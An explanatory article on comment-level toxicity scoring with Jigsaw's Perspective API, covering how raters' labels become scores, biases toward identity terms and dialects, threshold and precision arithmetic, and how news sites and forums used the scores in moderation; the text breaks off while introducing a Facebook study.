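# Comment-Level Toxicity Scoring and What It Misses in Conversations

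## What comment-level toxicity scoring is and who uses it

Comment-level toxicity scoring uses software to estimate how likely readers are to find an online comment rude or abusive. The program takes the text of one comment and returns a number between 0 and 1, usually without regard to the messages around it. Suppose a woman comments on a local news story that her brother, who has Down's syndrome, has just started his first job at the library, and a stranger replies, "They really will hire anybody these days." The reply insults her brother, but a program given only the text of the reply cannot distinguish it from a mild complaint about employers.

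Context can also make a comment less toxic. For example, "you absolute monster" is praise under a photograph of a five-layer cake. In *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2020) gave 250 randomly chosen comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages to two groups of crowd workers. Only one group could also read the preceding comment and the discussion's title. That group judged 13 comments (5.2%) differently, some as more toxic and others as less. The sample is too small to establish the true rate, as the researchers note, but the effect was statistically significant.

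The best-known tool for scoring comments is Perspective API, which Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched in 2017 and will close on 31 December 2026. (An API, or application programming interface, is a service that other programs call, here over the internet.)

### Scores, errors and threads

A program of this sort is a classifier, which learns from examples labelled by people how to sort items into categories. It outputs a score, such as 0.62, rather than a category, so somebody has to choose a threshold at or above which a comment counts as toxic.

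A Perspective score estimates how likely a reader is to perceive a comment as toxic, not how severe the comment is, as Rieder and Skop (2021) explain in *The fabrics of machine moderation*, a study of how Jigsaw built and ran Perspective. *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026), a study of chatbots that try to reason with people who post abuse, includes a sample of comments that moderators had removed and Perspective had flagged. In that sample, "Honestly fuck you for that" scored 0.93, while a much longer comment that heaped insults on another user's Indian parents scored 0.86. The short comment is more obviously toxic, but few people would consider it the worse of the two.

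Classifiers miss some toxic comments and flag some non-toxic ones, and three rates describe these errors. Suppose a moderator has 1,000 comments and human raters call 50 of them toxic, a prevalence of 5%. If the classifier flags 40 of those 50 at some threshold, its true positive rate is 80%. If it also flags 95 of the 950 non-toxic comments, its false positive rate is 10%. Precision, the share of flagged comments that are toxic, is then 40 out of 135, or about 30%. If half of the 1,000 comments were toxic, a classifier with the same true and false positive rates would flag 400 toxic comments and 50 non-toxic ones, and its precision would be 89%. A precision figure measured on other data is therefore of little use to a moderator who doesn't know the prevalence of toxicity in that data.

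The remaining terms describe the structure of a conversation. Suppose Ann comments on an article, Ben replies to Ann, Carla replies to Ben, and Dev also replies to Ann. Ann's comment and all the replies below it make up a thread. Ben's comment is the parent comment of Carla's. A comment's reply depth is the number of steps back to the start of the thread, which is one for Ben and Dev and two for Carla. Comment-level scoring uses none of this information, so Carla's words would get the same score if she posted them in a different thread in reply to someone else.

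### A request to Perspective and its answer

Using Perspective takes little programming. In Google's walkthrough, *Get started with Perspective API*, the user's program sends text and the name of the quality to score, and receives a number. A friendly greeting gets a low toxicity score, and another sample comment gets 0.9 out of 1.0.

The tool scores comments on separate qualities called attributes. The main one is toxicity, which Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that tends to drive people out of a discussion. Five others reached full production status: severe toxicity, insult, threat, identity attack (abuse aimed at someone's ethnicity, religion, sexuality and so on) and profanity. A single request can return all six scores, and they can differ because a cheerful comment full of swearing, for example,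 is profane but doesn't threaten anyone.

Rieder and Skop trace another, more experimental group of attributes to the New York Times, which gave Jigsaw 16 million comments going back to 2007, along with the reasons its moderators had recorded for rejecting some of them. The resulting attributes include "incoherent", "unsubstantial" and a catch-all, "likely to reject", which estimates whether a Times moderator would have rejected the comment. That is a narrower question than whether a comment is toxic, and it is clear whose standards apply.

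An early version of Google's technical reference, *Perspective Comment Analyzer API*, describes optional request fields for the article under discussion, the parent comment, or a list of earlier messages. But when Rieder and Skop examined the service, it classified each text individually and without context. Researchers who wanted the parent comment to affect the score have had to paste it in front of the reply and send the two as one text, as in *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021).

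Google could keep the text it received unless the request included an instruction not to store it. According to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a critical review of the tool's decade in research, the tool scored only the first 501 characters of each text, a limit missing from the published documentation. An insult after that point would not have affected the score.

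### From Wikipedia to the newspapers

Jigsaw began in 2010 as Google Ideas and was renamed in 2016. Rieder and Skop trace Perspective to a meeting between its developers and women targeted in Gamergate, a harassment campaign in the video game world whose participants had tried to drive them offline. The developers concluded that abuse silences people and that careful human moderation works, but that there are far too many comments for humans to read, so machine learning seemed the obvious remedy.

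A collaboration with Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, laid the groundwork for toxicity scoring. Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2017), in *Ex Machina*, collected human judgements on more than 100,000 comments from the public pages where Wikipedia editors argue over articles, trained a classifier to imitate those judgements, and used it to label 63 million more comments. The study covered personal attacks, a narrower category than toxicity, but toxicity scoring adopted the same method of training a classifier on crowdsourced labels.

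Google and Jigsaw opened Perspective to publishers in February 2017. Nieman Lab reported in *This tool from Google parent Alphabet tries to tackle toxic comments* (2017) that the first testers were the New York Times, the Guardian, the Economist and Wikipedia. According to Google's launch announcement, *When computers learn to swear*, Times staff read every comment before it appeared, an average of 11,000 a day, so the paper could offer comments on only about a tenth of its articles. With Perspective, moderators could sort the queue by score and handle the easy cases in batches.

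How much this helped is less certain than the publicity suggests. Adams (2018), a Jigsaw product manager, wrote in *New York Times: Using AI to host better conversations* that the Times had tripled the number of articles open to comments. A February 2021 Jigsaw press release quoted the Times's community editor as putting the increase at "about a third". Tripling from a tenth would bring the share to roughly a third of all articles, so one of the two claims may be misworded. Both figures come from the company that made the tool, and neither separates the tool's effect from that of the money and staff the Times was putting into moderation anyway.

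Other customers used the score differently. Coral, a commenting system that Vox Media sells to news sites, warned people that their comment might break the rules before they posted it. FACEIT, a gaming platform, issued warnings and bans based on the score, which players could appeal to a human moderator. Jigsaw's own browser extension, Tune, let readers choose how much toxicity they wanted to see on sites such as YouTube and Reddit.

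The service grew quickly. Jigsaw counted 500 million requests a day in February 2021, and its later retrospective, *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI*, reports almost two billion uses a day by more than 1,000 partners. Hartmann and colleagues mistakenly give the 2021 figure as the peak. At first the service accepted only English. By 2021 it covered at least six languages, all European, and it eventually reached 18, including Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Korean. It was always free, but users had to apply for access, and Jigsaw never made clear how it chose among them.

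### What researchers did with it

Academics adopted Perspective as readily as publishers did. Hartmann and colleagues searched three scholarly databases and found 768 records. They removed duplicates, irrelevant papers and papers they could not obtain, then added a dozen by following citations, for a total of 241 papers that used or studied the tool. They sorted these papers by the role Perspective played in each.

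| Part played by Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| Baseline model, against which researchers compare other detectors | 83 |
| Instrument for evaluating the output of language models | 61 |
| Instrument for measuring online discourse | 50 |
| Filter for the text on which developers train language models | 29 |
| Object of a critique | 18 |
| Total | 241 |

Well over half of these papers, 140 in all, used Perspective as a measuring instrument or filter while studying something else, so anything the tool missed or misjudged carried over into their results. The baseline papers are slightly less exposed to this problem because they compare Perspective's scores with human labels. But agreement with hate speech labels shows only how well a toxicity score tracks hate speech, not how well it measures toxicity.

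*When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* (2026), a recent study that used these scores, examines the advice people find online when someone is using technology to abuse them. The researchers requested scores on all six attributes for 10,845 English Reddit comments, treated any score above 0.5 as positive, and counted the flagged comments in each thread. They noted that a thread may contain both supportive and harmful comments, and that a score signals harmful language but does not establish what the commenter meant. The study's design is typical in using measurements of single comments to answer a question about threads.

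Language model developers used the tool to remove toxic passages from training text, and evaluators used it to score what the finished models wrote. It was part of RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings for testing whether a model will continue them abusively, and of HELM, a large suite of tests for comparing models.

The total of 241 papers is more reliable than the breakdown by type of use. The first author sorted the papers by hand, and the team used a language model to repeat the sorting as a check. The two agreed on whether a paper belonged in the review in 97% of cases, but on the type of use in only 80%. After reviewing the disagreements, the team changed three labels. Half of the original records came from the archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics, so the review may undercount political scientists and communication scholars.

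### Why they chose it

Researchers used Perspective partly because it was free. It returned a score in about a tenth of a second, and Jigsaw would raise the usage quota on request, so a graduate student could score millions of comments without a budget. It was also easy to use, because the text needed no preparation and the result was a single number that seemed self-explanatory. For studies outside English, few other tools had comparable coverage.

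Jigsaw was also more forthcoming than most companies. It published descriptions of its models, advice on thresholds, several large sets of labelled comments and some of its own findings of bias. In realistic tests, Perspective beat the hate speech classifiers that academics had built, though it still performed poorly. Hartmann and colleagues also point to timing. Perspective appeared in the year that Germany passed a law obliging platforms to remove plainly illegal content, when demand for automatic moderation was rising and research on it was young. The names of Google, Wikimedia and the New York Times also gave the tool credibility before anyone had properly validated it.

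Once the standard benchmarks and well-known studies relied on Perspective, new researchers who wanted comparable results had good reason to use it too. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that researchers chose it because it had become the established point of reference, not necessarily because it was the most valid tool available. They acknowledge that this part of their case rests on qualitative evidence and their survey of the literature. Their conclusion is still plausible, because people kept using Perspective despite its known faults.

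### The closure

Jigsaw stopped taking new requests for access to Perspective in February 2026. Its closure notice, *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, attributes the decision to advances in AI, which have left "less demand for a standalone tool specific to this area", and to a shift in Jigsaw's mission toward other problems. Jigsaw is offering no direct help with migration, but points users to tools that Perspective inspired. After 31 December, nobody outside Google will be able to use Perspective to score new comments or rescore old ones to check published results.

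## How raters' judgements become a toxicity score

What a toxicity score measures depends on which question raters answer about each comment, who the raters are, and how their answers are converted into a number.

### The question

Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity requires a comment to be both rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive someone out of the discussion. The instructions for raters, which Rieder and Skop quote, are less strict: "a rude, disrespectful, unreasonable comment or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave". Hartmann and colleagues point out that the "or" lets a comment qualify by meeting either condition.

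The difference affects ordinary comments. "What a stupid headline" is rude but would make hardly anyone leave a discussion, so it is toxic under the raters' instructions but not under the public definition. A calm, graphic account of a road accident might drive readers away without being rude, so a rater could also call it toxic.

Jigsaw's materials also differ on whose reaction raters should consider. Slides from a Jigsaw talk, posted by the conference organiser Data Council, show a question that joins the two conditions and asks whether the comment would make "you" leave. The instructions refer to "a user", and the website refers to "someone". A rater used to rowdy forums might stay in a discussion that he expects other people to leave.

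It is also doubtful that toxic comments reliably make people leave. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues (2025) in which people spent less time on social media after the researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds. They also cite Saveski and colleagues (2021), who found that toxic conversations on Twitter tended to grow larger and deeper than others. Neither result rules out harm, since the people who join a quarrel may not be those it drives away. But a rater asked to predict whether "someone" will leave has to guess which readers to think about.

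Raters chose among four answers: "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" and "Not Toxic". They also answered yes-or-no questions about insults, threats, profanity, sexual content and attacks on identity, which supplied the labels for the separate attributes. Jigsaw derived severe toxicity from the four-way answers, rather than from a separate question, to detect what raters called very toxic.

### From votes to a fraction

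The Wikipedia study *Ex Machina* used raters' answers to train a classifier to detect personal attacks. Raters found attacks in only 0.9% of 37,611 comments drawn at random from Wikipedia's discussion pages, too few for a classifier to learn from. The researchers therefore added 78,126 comments by users blocked for personal attacks, taken from around the time of each block, and 16.9% of these were attacks. Attacks made up 11.7% of the combined set of 115,737 comments, about thirteen times the rate in the random sample.

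The researchers tried several versions of the question on 1,000 comments and kept the one on which raters agreed most. Prospective raters had to pass a ten-question test, and at least ten people then judged each comment. Even so, agreement was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.45 (0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement), in line with similar studies.

Raters could also record that a comment reported someone else's attack, as in "Bob said Henri sucks". The study did not use that answer, so a complaint that quoted an insult apparently also counted as an attack.

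There are two ways to turn ten votes into a label. One is to take the majority's view, which gives the same label to a comment that six raters call an attack and one that all ten do. The other is to keep the fraction, so that seven votes out of ten become 0.7. The researchers trained classifiers both ways, and those trained on fractions did better, even at predicting the majority's view.

The choice also changes what the score means. If a classifier learns from fractions, a score of 0.7 is a prediction that 70% of raters would call the comment an attack. If it learns from majority labels, the same score is an estimated 70% chance that most raters would.

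The researchers tested the classifier by comparing it with human raters. They split each comment's raters into two groups, treated one group's combined verdict as the truth, and measured how well the other group predicted it. The classifier predicted that verdict about as well as the pooled answers of three raters did, so the researchers used the classifier to score their full collection of 63 million comments.

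They deliberately gave the classifier only the text of the comment, not the author's history or the surrounding discussion. This meant that anyone could test it by typing in a sentence, and that it could work on sites other than Wikipedia.

Jigsaw's larger public collection is named after Civil Comments, a commenting system that about 50 English-language news sites used between 2015 and 2017. When the system shut down, its owners released the public comments as an archive, and Jigsaw paid people to label about two million of them. According to the catalogue for Google's machine learning library TensorFlow, each toxicity label is the fraction of raters who called the comment toxic, and the raters could not see the parent comment.

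VentureBeat reported that almost 9,000 people rated the collection and that most comments had three to ten raters. With so few raters, the fraction who call a comment toxic is noisy. Suppose 70% of all possible raters would call a comment toxic. If ten raters judge it, there is about a 15% chance that five or fewer will call it toxic. If three judge it, there is about a 22% chance that most will call it non-toxic. A classifier can average out some of this noise over millions of comments, but the noise remains when someone checks a score against a single comment's label.

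### Whose judgement it is

Chance only partly explains why raters disagree. For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), Kumar, Kelley and colleagues asked 17,280 people in the United States to rate 20 comments each from Twitter, Reddit and the message board 4chan. Five people rated each of the 107,620 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". One tweet that called somebody a weirdo who made memes all day got two ratings of "very toxic", one "moderately", one "slightly" and one "not at all".

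All five raters gave the same answer for only 15% of the comments. That figure exaggerates the disagreement over ordinary comments, because the researchers chose many with middling Perspective scores, the kind that people in a pilot survey had disagreed about most. The raters also had to match exactly on a five-point scale, which is a stricter test than agreeing on a yes or no.

The differences between groups of raters are more informative. The table gives the odds that a person with a certain trait would rate a comment at least moderately toxic, relative to someone without that trait, with the other traits in the analysis held constant.

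| Rater | Compared with | Relative odds |
|---|---|---|
| Considers religion very important | Considers it not important | 1.84 |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.64 |
| Has been a target of toxic content | Has not | 1.48 |
| Parent | Not a parent | 1.33 |
| Aged 18–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.24 |
| Racial or ethnic minority | Non-minority | 1.13 |
| Has witnessed toxic content | Has not | 0.78 |

Converted to probabilities, odds 1.64 times as high mean that if a rater who isn't LGBTQ+ has a 30% chance of calling a comment toxic, an otherwise similar LGBTQ+ rater has about a 41% chance. Men's and women's odds did not differ significantly.

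The same comment can get different labels from different groups of raters, and averaging can hide the judgement of the people who understand it best. Suppose ten people rate a sly remark about gay men, and only the two gay raters recognise it as toxic. The label is 0.2, and a classifier trained on such labels will tend to score similar remarks as mostly harmless. Jigsaw later studied this problem, and research listed on the Perspective API website found that raters' identities had a statistically significant effect on how they labelled comments about identity.

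### The 2022 model

Early versions of Perspective converted each word into a list of numbers representing its meaning and passed these lists to a neural network. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a replacement that does not divide text into words. At publication, the new model served only the ten languages that Jigsaw had added in December 2021. English and the other languages Perspective already supported still ran on older models, though Jigsaw planned to move them to the new one.

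The new model reads text as bytes, the units in which computers store it. An English letter takes one byte, most Chinese characters take three and most emoji take four. Most other language models of the time split text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, which works badly for misspellings, emoji and comments that mix languages.

A single byte means very little, so the model learns to combine bytes into larger blocks. It represents each byte as a vector, which is a list of numbers. At each position in the text it considers blocks of one, two, three and four bytes, condenses each block into a single vector, and gives each block a score. It then converts the four scores into weights that add up to 1 and calculates a weighted sum:

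x̂ᵢ = P₁,ᵢX₁,ᵢ + P₂,ᵢX₂,ᵢ + P₃,ᵢX₃,ᵢ + P₄,ᵢX₄,ᵢ

Here X₃,ᵢ is the vector for the three-byte block at position i, and P₃,ᵢ is its weight. In the word "idiot", for example, the model might put most of the weight on the four-byte block "idio". It learns the weights during training, according to what helps it predict, without being given a list of useful blocks. Finally, it merges neighbouring positions, which halves the length of the sequence and makes the later steps faster.

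The shortened sequence goes into a transformer encoder, a stack of layers in which each position takes in information from the others. This is how the "not" in "you're not stupid" can change the effect of "stupid".

In the last step, the model condenses the encoder's output into one vector for the whole comment, then uses that vector to calculate a separate number between 0 and 1 for each attribute. Only this final calculation differs between attributes.

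Training had two stages. In the first, the model learned to fill in missing stretches of text. Half of the text came from web pages in many languages, and half from a private collection of about 4.6 billion comments and messages, including some that Perspective's users had sent for scoring. In the second stage, the model learned from 38 million records that people had labelled for toxicity. These covered 18 languages, but most were in English.

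Perspective's 501-character limit, which Hartmann and colleagues attribute to work by Talas and Hutchings (2023), is a particular problem for researchers who paste the parent comment in front of a reply. If the parent is 450 characters long, only about 50 characters of the reply affect the score, and if it is longer than 501, none do. Lees and colleagues trained their model on sequences of up to 512 bytes, which is close enough to the limit to suggest a connection. If the limit were actually measured in bytes, a comment in Chinese would have reached it after about 170 characters.

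### How well the model ranks comments

Lees and colleagues evaluated the model mainly by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. Suppose two toxic comments score 0.9 and 0.4, and two non-toxic comments score 0.6 and 0.2. The toxic comment scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of one toxic and one non-toxic comment, so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

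The researchers built two versions, one with 102 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and one with 268 million. Jigsaw put the larger one into service. The table compares both with an older type of model, a multilingual BERT with 235 million parameters that Jigsaw had trained on the same private collection of comments. The test comments came from Perspective's traffic.

| Language | Multilingual BERT | Smaller new model | Larger new model |
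|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.982 | 0.977 | 0.977 |
| Chinese | 0.925 | 0.975 | 0.974 |
| Arabic | 0.762 | 0.899 | 0.908 |
| Japanese | 0.649 | 0.867 | 0.896 |
| Indonesian | 0.812 | 0.794 | 0.819 |
| Average of 12 languages | 0.840 | 0.910 | 0.919 |

The new design's gains were mostly outside English. On English comments it was slightly worse than BERT and barely better than the version of Perspective already in use, which scored 0.974.

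These results are good, but they measure agreement with raters. Hartmann and colleagues note that the labels in toxicity benchmarks usually come from the same rating scheme as Perspective's training data, so a high AUC shows that the model has learned the scheme, but not whether the scheme captures toxicity. Raters who saw only the words "They really will hire anybody these days" would probably call them harmless, so a low score would count as correct even for the reply that insulted a woman's brother.

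The model did far worse on hostility that isn't obvious from the wording. Even after Lees and colleagues trained it further on comments labelled for covert toxicity, such as microaggressions (small slights against members of a group), the larger version reached an AUC of only 0.607. An existing toxicity classifier scored 0.520, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Faulty labels may partly explain these results, since TensorFlow warned in its catalogue in June 2022 of a possible quality problem with the covert toxicity labels.

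### What a score of 0.8 means

According to Jigsaw's documentation, as quoted by a user in a GitHub discussion, a toxicity score of 0.8 for "You are an idiot" means that 8 out of 10 people would consider it toxic. This is what one would expect from a classifier trained on the fraction of raters who judged each comment toxic.

Hartmann and colleagues argue that the scores don't correspond to rater agreement, severity or the prevalence of toxic comments. Jigsaw normalised the scores against a collection in which half the comments were toxic, according to the company documentation they cite, but few real forums have that proportion.

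Some arithmetic shows why the even split matters. Suppose that in the balanced collection, 80% of comments scoring 0.8 really are toxic, which is odds of 4 to 1. To adjust for a real forum, multiply the odds by the ratio of toxic to non-toxic comments there:

odds in the forum = score / (1 − score) × prevalence / (1 − prevalence)

If 5% of the forum's comments are toxic, the odds before scoring are 1 to 19. Multiplying by 4 gives odds of 4 to 19, so a comment that scores 0.8 has about a 17% chance of being toxic. The same effect lowers precision when toxic comments are rare. The calculation assumes that the forum's toxic comments resemble those in the balanced collection, and that its non-toxic comments do too.

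The survey by Kumar and colleagues provides a check on the documentation's interpretation of a score. Among comments that Perspective scored at 0.9 or above, the typical rater found only about half to be at least moderately toxic (the paper gives 45%, 50% and 51% in different places). The survey's high share of disputed comments doesn't explain this result, because the comparison covers only the highest scores. The survey's raters answered a different question on a different scale, so the result does not prove that Jigsaw's own raters would have disagreed with the score. It does show that reading 0.9 as "nine people in ten" is unsafe for anyone who hasn't checked it on their own comments.

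A score does not measure severity, because each label is only the fraction of raters who objected to the comment, however strongly they objected. A comment that seven out of ten raters find mildly rude gets a label of 0.7, and so does one that seven find vile and three see nothing wrong with.

Equal scores on different attributes also don't mean the same thing. The Data Council slides give "Shut up. You're an idiot!" sample scores of 0.9 for toxicity but only 0.4 for insult, the same as for profanity. The numbers may be only illustrative, but the comment is plainly an insult and contains no swear word, so the equal scores don't mean it is as profane as it is insulting.

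The safest use of a score is to compare it with other scores on the same attribute. On the Conversation AI project page, Jigsaw describes the toxicity score as reflecting how similar a text is to comments that people have called toxic or likely to make them leave. This description is more modest than Jigsaw's "8 out of 10" and easier to defend. It means that a comment scoring 0.8 is more similar to those comments than one scoring 0.5.

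### Harmless words that raise the score

Similarity to toxic comments is a poor guide to toxicity when harmless and abusive comments share the same words. Kumar and colleagues read the 100 comments whose toxicity Perspective most overestimated compared with their raters. It overestimated 82 of them because of profanity that the raters didn't mind, as in "holy shit, you are perfect!", which scored 0.83. Of the 100 comments it most underestimated, 39 were attacks on minorities, women or LGBTQ+ people.

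Words for groups of people cause the same problem as swearing. Soon after the launch, users found that Perspective gave high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay black woman". A person familiar with Jigsaw told Fortune (2017) that such phrases often appeared in comments that also contained offensive language. According to Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, Jigsaw had already checked its raters' labels for accuracy, but found the cause only in a second audit of the training data. Most of the comments that mentioned race, religion or gender were toxic, so the model had learned to associate the words themselves with toxicity.

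This bias can therefore arise even when raters are careful and unprejudiced. In Civil Comments, raters called 8% of all comments toxic, but 28% of those that mentioned gay or lesbian people. Even if all those labels are right, a model can improve its predictions by raising the score of any comment that contains the word "gay".

Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw described the problem and a remedy in 2018. They listed 51 common identity terms and added passages from Wikipedia articles containing them to the training data, labelled non-toxic, until the terms were no more common in toxic text than other words. To test for the bias, they put identity terms into template sentences. Some of these appear in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification* (2019), including the harmless "Being [identity] is wonderful" and the toxic "You are a moronic [identity]". Changing the group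 named doesn't change whether either sentence is toxic.

In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) used sentences of this kind to compare the first version of Perspective with the corrected version of August 2018. They measured how often a harmless sentence containing a term scored lower than a toxic sentence without it. The figure rose from 43%, which is worse than chance, to 91% for "homosexual", from 57% to 84% for "gay", and from 67% to 98% for "lesbian".

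But the correction did less than these figures suggest. Borkan and colleagues' comparisons between harmless sentences imply that one containing "gay" outscored one without it about 98% of the time in the first version and 97% in the corrected one. This may not matter to a moderator who removes only the highest-scoring comments, but it could mislead a researcher who compares the average scores of two forums. A friendly forum for gay men could appear more toxic than an equally friendly one for anglers.

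The improvement on real comments was also uneven. Scores clearly improved for comments under 100 characters, where the original bias was worst and where Jigsaw had added most of the new text, but little changed across comments of all lengths. Even among short comments, scores for those about Black and Asian people did not improve, and Jigsaw had added no non-toxic text for those groups.

*Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (2020) proposes giving the existing training examples different weights, instead of adding text, to correct for distortion in how the data was selected. On three datasets, this reduced the bias about as well as changing the data did, and it required no new labels.

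The 2022 model still had the problem in some languages. Lees and colleagues tested it on about two million template sentences in 12 languages. Most results were good, but in Korean and Japanese, harmless sentences containing a word for "homosexual" scored as high as or higher than toxic sentences about other groups at least half the time.

### Dialects and languages

Dialect can mislead a classifier just as identity terms do. Hartmann and colleagues, citing Sap and colleagues (2019) among others, report that Perspective and academic classifiers flagged African-American English disproportionately often. Outsiders can measure this disparity, but its cause is harder to establish than it was for "gay". Raters unfamiliar with the dialect may have mistaken friendly banter for abuse, the instructions may have encouraged them to, or the training data may have contained too few harmless examples.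 Outsiders cannot tell which, because although Jigsaw released many of its labelled comments, it trained Perspective on a wider private collection and did not document who had labelled that collection.

Nogara and colleagues (2025), cited by Hartmann and colleagues, found that Perspective gave German text higher toxicity scores than comparable text in other languages. A study comparing the average scores of German and French newspapers could therefore mistake this scoring difference for a real difference in toxicity.

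Ghosh and colleagues (2021) found that one abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. A moderator who applied the same threshold to both languages would have caught the English insult and missed the Hindi one. A single word can't establish an error rate, and the test probably predates the multilingual model that Jigsaw launched in December 2021.

Even within one language, slightly rewording an abusive comment can lower its score while its meaning remains obvious to a human reader.

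Despite these faults, Perspective beat the academic classifiers in the realistic hate speech tests that Tonneau and colleagues (2025) ran. Lees and colleagues also got a competitive result from an earlier version, which they tested on tweets labelled for hatred of women and immigrants, a task for which Jigsaw had not trained it. It scored 52.0 out of 100 on a measure that combines precision with the true positive rate. A model that other researchers had trained for this task averaged 52.3, though its best run reached 55.5.

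## Setting a threshold and acting on the score

A moderator who wants to act on scores needs to choose a threshold. Lowering it catches more abuse but also flags more harmless comments. The best threshold depends on what happens to a flagged comment, since deleting a harmless comment does more damage than asking a moderator to look at it.

### When toxic comments are rare

Suppose that at some threshold a classifier catches 80% of toxic comments and flags 5% of the rest. The table shows the results for 10,000 comments from a test set that is half toxic and 10,000 from a forum where 1% are toxic.

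| | Test set | Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 5,000 | 100 |
| Non-toxic comments | 5,000 | 9,900 |
| Toxic comments flagged | 4,000 | 80 |
| Non-toxic comments flagged | 250 | 495 |
| Precision | 94% | 14% |

If the forum deletes every flagged comment, it removes about six harmless comments for each toxic one and leaves 20 toxic comments up. If it sends the flagged comments to a moderator instead, she reads 575 comments rather than 10,000. At ten seconds each, that takes her about an hour and a half instead of 28 hours, and she still finds 80 of the 100 toxic comments. The classifier is therefore very useful for choosing which comments a person should read, but unfit to delete them on its own.

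Publishing the unflagged comments without review is also fairly safe, because only 20 of the 9,425 are toxic. But those 20 may include some of the most cruel comments, since veiled abuse tends to score low.

A higher threshold improves precision but misses more abuse. If the classifier catches half of the 100 toxic comments and wrongly flags 0.5% of the 9,900 harmless ones, the forum gets about 50 correct flags and 50 wrong ones. To reach 90% precision while catching 80 toxic comments, the classifier could wrongly flag at most eight harmless ones, or less than 0.1% of them.

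Researchers who count flagged comments face the same problem. In the example, the classifier flags 5.75% of the forum's comments, nearly six times the true share of toxic ones. A second forum with twice as many toxic comments would have 650 flagged comments, only 13% more than the first. Counting flagged comments therefore exaggerates how toxic both forums are and hides most of the difference between them.

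### Choosing the threshold

One way to choose a threshold is to compare the costs of the two kinds of mistake. Let W be the harm of removing a harmless comment and M the harm of leaving a toxic one up. Removal does less expected harm when

probability that the comment is toxic > W / (W + M)

A moderator who thinks a wrongful removal is four times as bad as a missed insult should remove a comment only if it is more than 80% likely to be toxic. The score threshold should be higher than 0.8 where toxic comments are rare, because Perspective scores overstate the probability there. With the previous section's adjustment for prevalence, the threshold would be about 0.987 on a forum where 5% of comments are toxic, and about 0.997 where 1% are. Few classifiers are accurate enough for differences this small to mean much, so the moderator should check a sample of her own forum's comments on both sides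 of any threshold she is considering.

Jigsaw advised sites to base the threshold on how many moderators they have, according to a copy of its developer documentation kept by ModsysML, a moderation tool. A site with only a few moderators might publish every comment that scores below 0.9 and hold the rest for review. A large publisher might review every comment but spend more time on those between 0.3 and 0.7, where the model is least certain. Jigsaw told VentureBeat that most users, including the New York Times, set thresholds between 0.7 and 0.9.

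Reading mostly comments from the middle of the scale makes sense if the model is usually right about comments it scores high or low. A team should also check a few comments from each end, because some of the model's worst mistakes are there. "Holy shit, you are perfect!" scored 0.83, and a polite remark that is cruel in context may score close to zero.

The documentation recommends that social scientists studying harassment try thresholds of 0.7 and 0.9. It suggests 0.9 or 0.95 for developers filtering toxic text out of training data, because lower thresholds make bias more likely. For example, a filter that wrongly discards harmless comments containing the word "gay" leaves the next model with fewer harmless examples of the word to learn from. The study of advice on technology-enabled abuse described earlier used 0.5, which is lower than any of these recommendations.

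Jigsaw's documentation for Perspective lists fully automated moderation among the uses to avoid. According to the Conversation AI project page, this is because "the models make too many errors".

### Sorting the review queue

The New York Times used scores mainly to decide which comments its staff needed to read closely. Its tool, Moderator, developed with Jigsaw, estimated how likely a Times moderator was to reject each comment. According to Poynter (2017), the tool displayed comments as dots on a histogram, grouped by score. This let moderators see at a glance how many comments were probably acceptable and how many needed attention.

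Nieman Lab's *The New York Times, with a little help from automation* (2017) describes how the staff used this display. A moderator might check comments with a 17% to 20% chance of rejection, where mistakes were more likely than at the bottom of the scale. If those looked acceptable, the team could automatically publish everything from 0% to 20%. The community editor, Bassey Etim, had his team examine the tool's mistakes and consider how much each would matter to readers. Sections where moderators rejected few comments could then rely on automatic approval, while others stayed entirely under human control.

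At the time, Moderator was approving about 20% of comments automatically, according to Digital Trends. One person whom Rieder and Skop interviewed said that grouping comments by score also relieved moderators of the constant worry that something awful might come next.

The Times hoped to open 80% of its articles to comments by the end of 2017. Jigsaw later claimed that the share had tripled, but that would have brought it to only about 30%. The tool evidently saved some work, but not enough to meet the target.

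A site can also use scores for positive qualities to put good comments at the top, instead of only looking for bad ones.

### Holding, hiding and deleting comments

Some sites hold back high-scoring comments until a moderator has read them. Coral's *Toxic Comments*, a guide to its commenting system, describes a default threshold of 0.8. A commenter who exceeds it gets a warning and one chance to rewrite. If the new version scores below the threshold, it appears at once. Otherwise it goes to a moderator, who sees the score and decides whether to publish it.

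Discourse, which makes forum software, offered a plugin with separate thresholds for warning authors and alerting moderators. Its guide suggests about 0.85 for warnings and 0.9 for alerts. The warning threshold is lower because a mistaken warning takes only a moment of the author's time. According to the guide, "I f\*\*\*\*\*g love you man" would trigger an alert under the default settings for toxicity, but not under the severe toxicity model. A forum whose members swear affectionately would do better with the severe toxicity model, for which the guide considers a threshold of 0.7 reasonable.

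Facebook has gone further and deleted some comments without waiting for a moderator. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, studied how this affected later behaviour. Cheng worked for Facebook's owner, Meta, and the other two for a Swiss university. The three researchers used 412 million public comments that US adults posted in English between June and August 2022.

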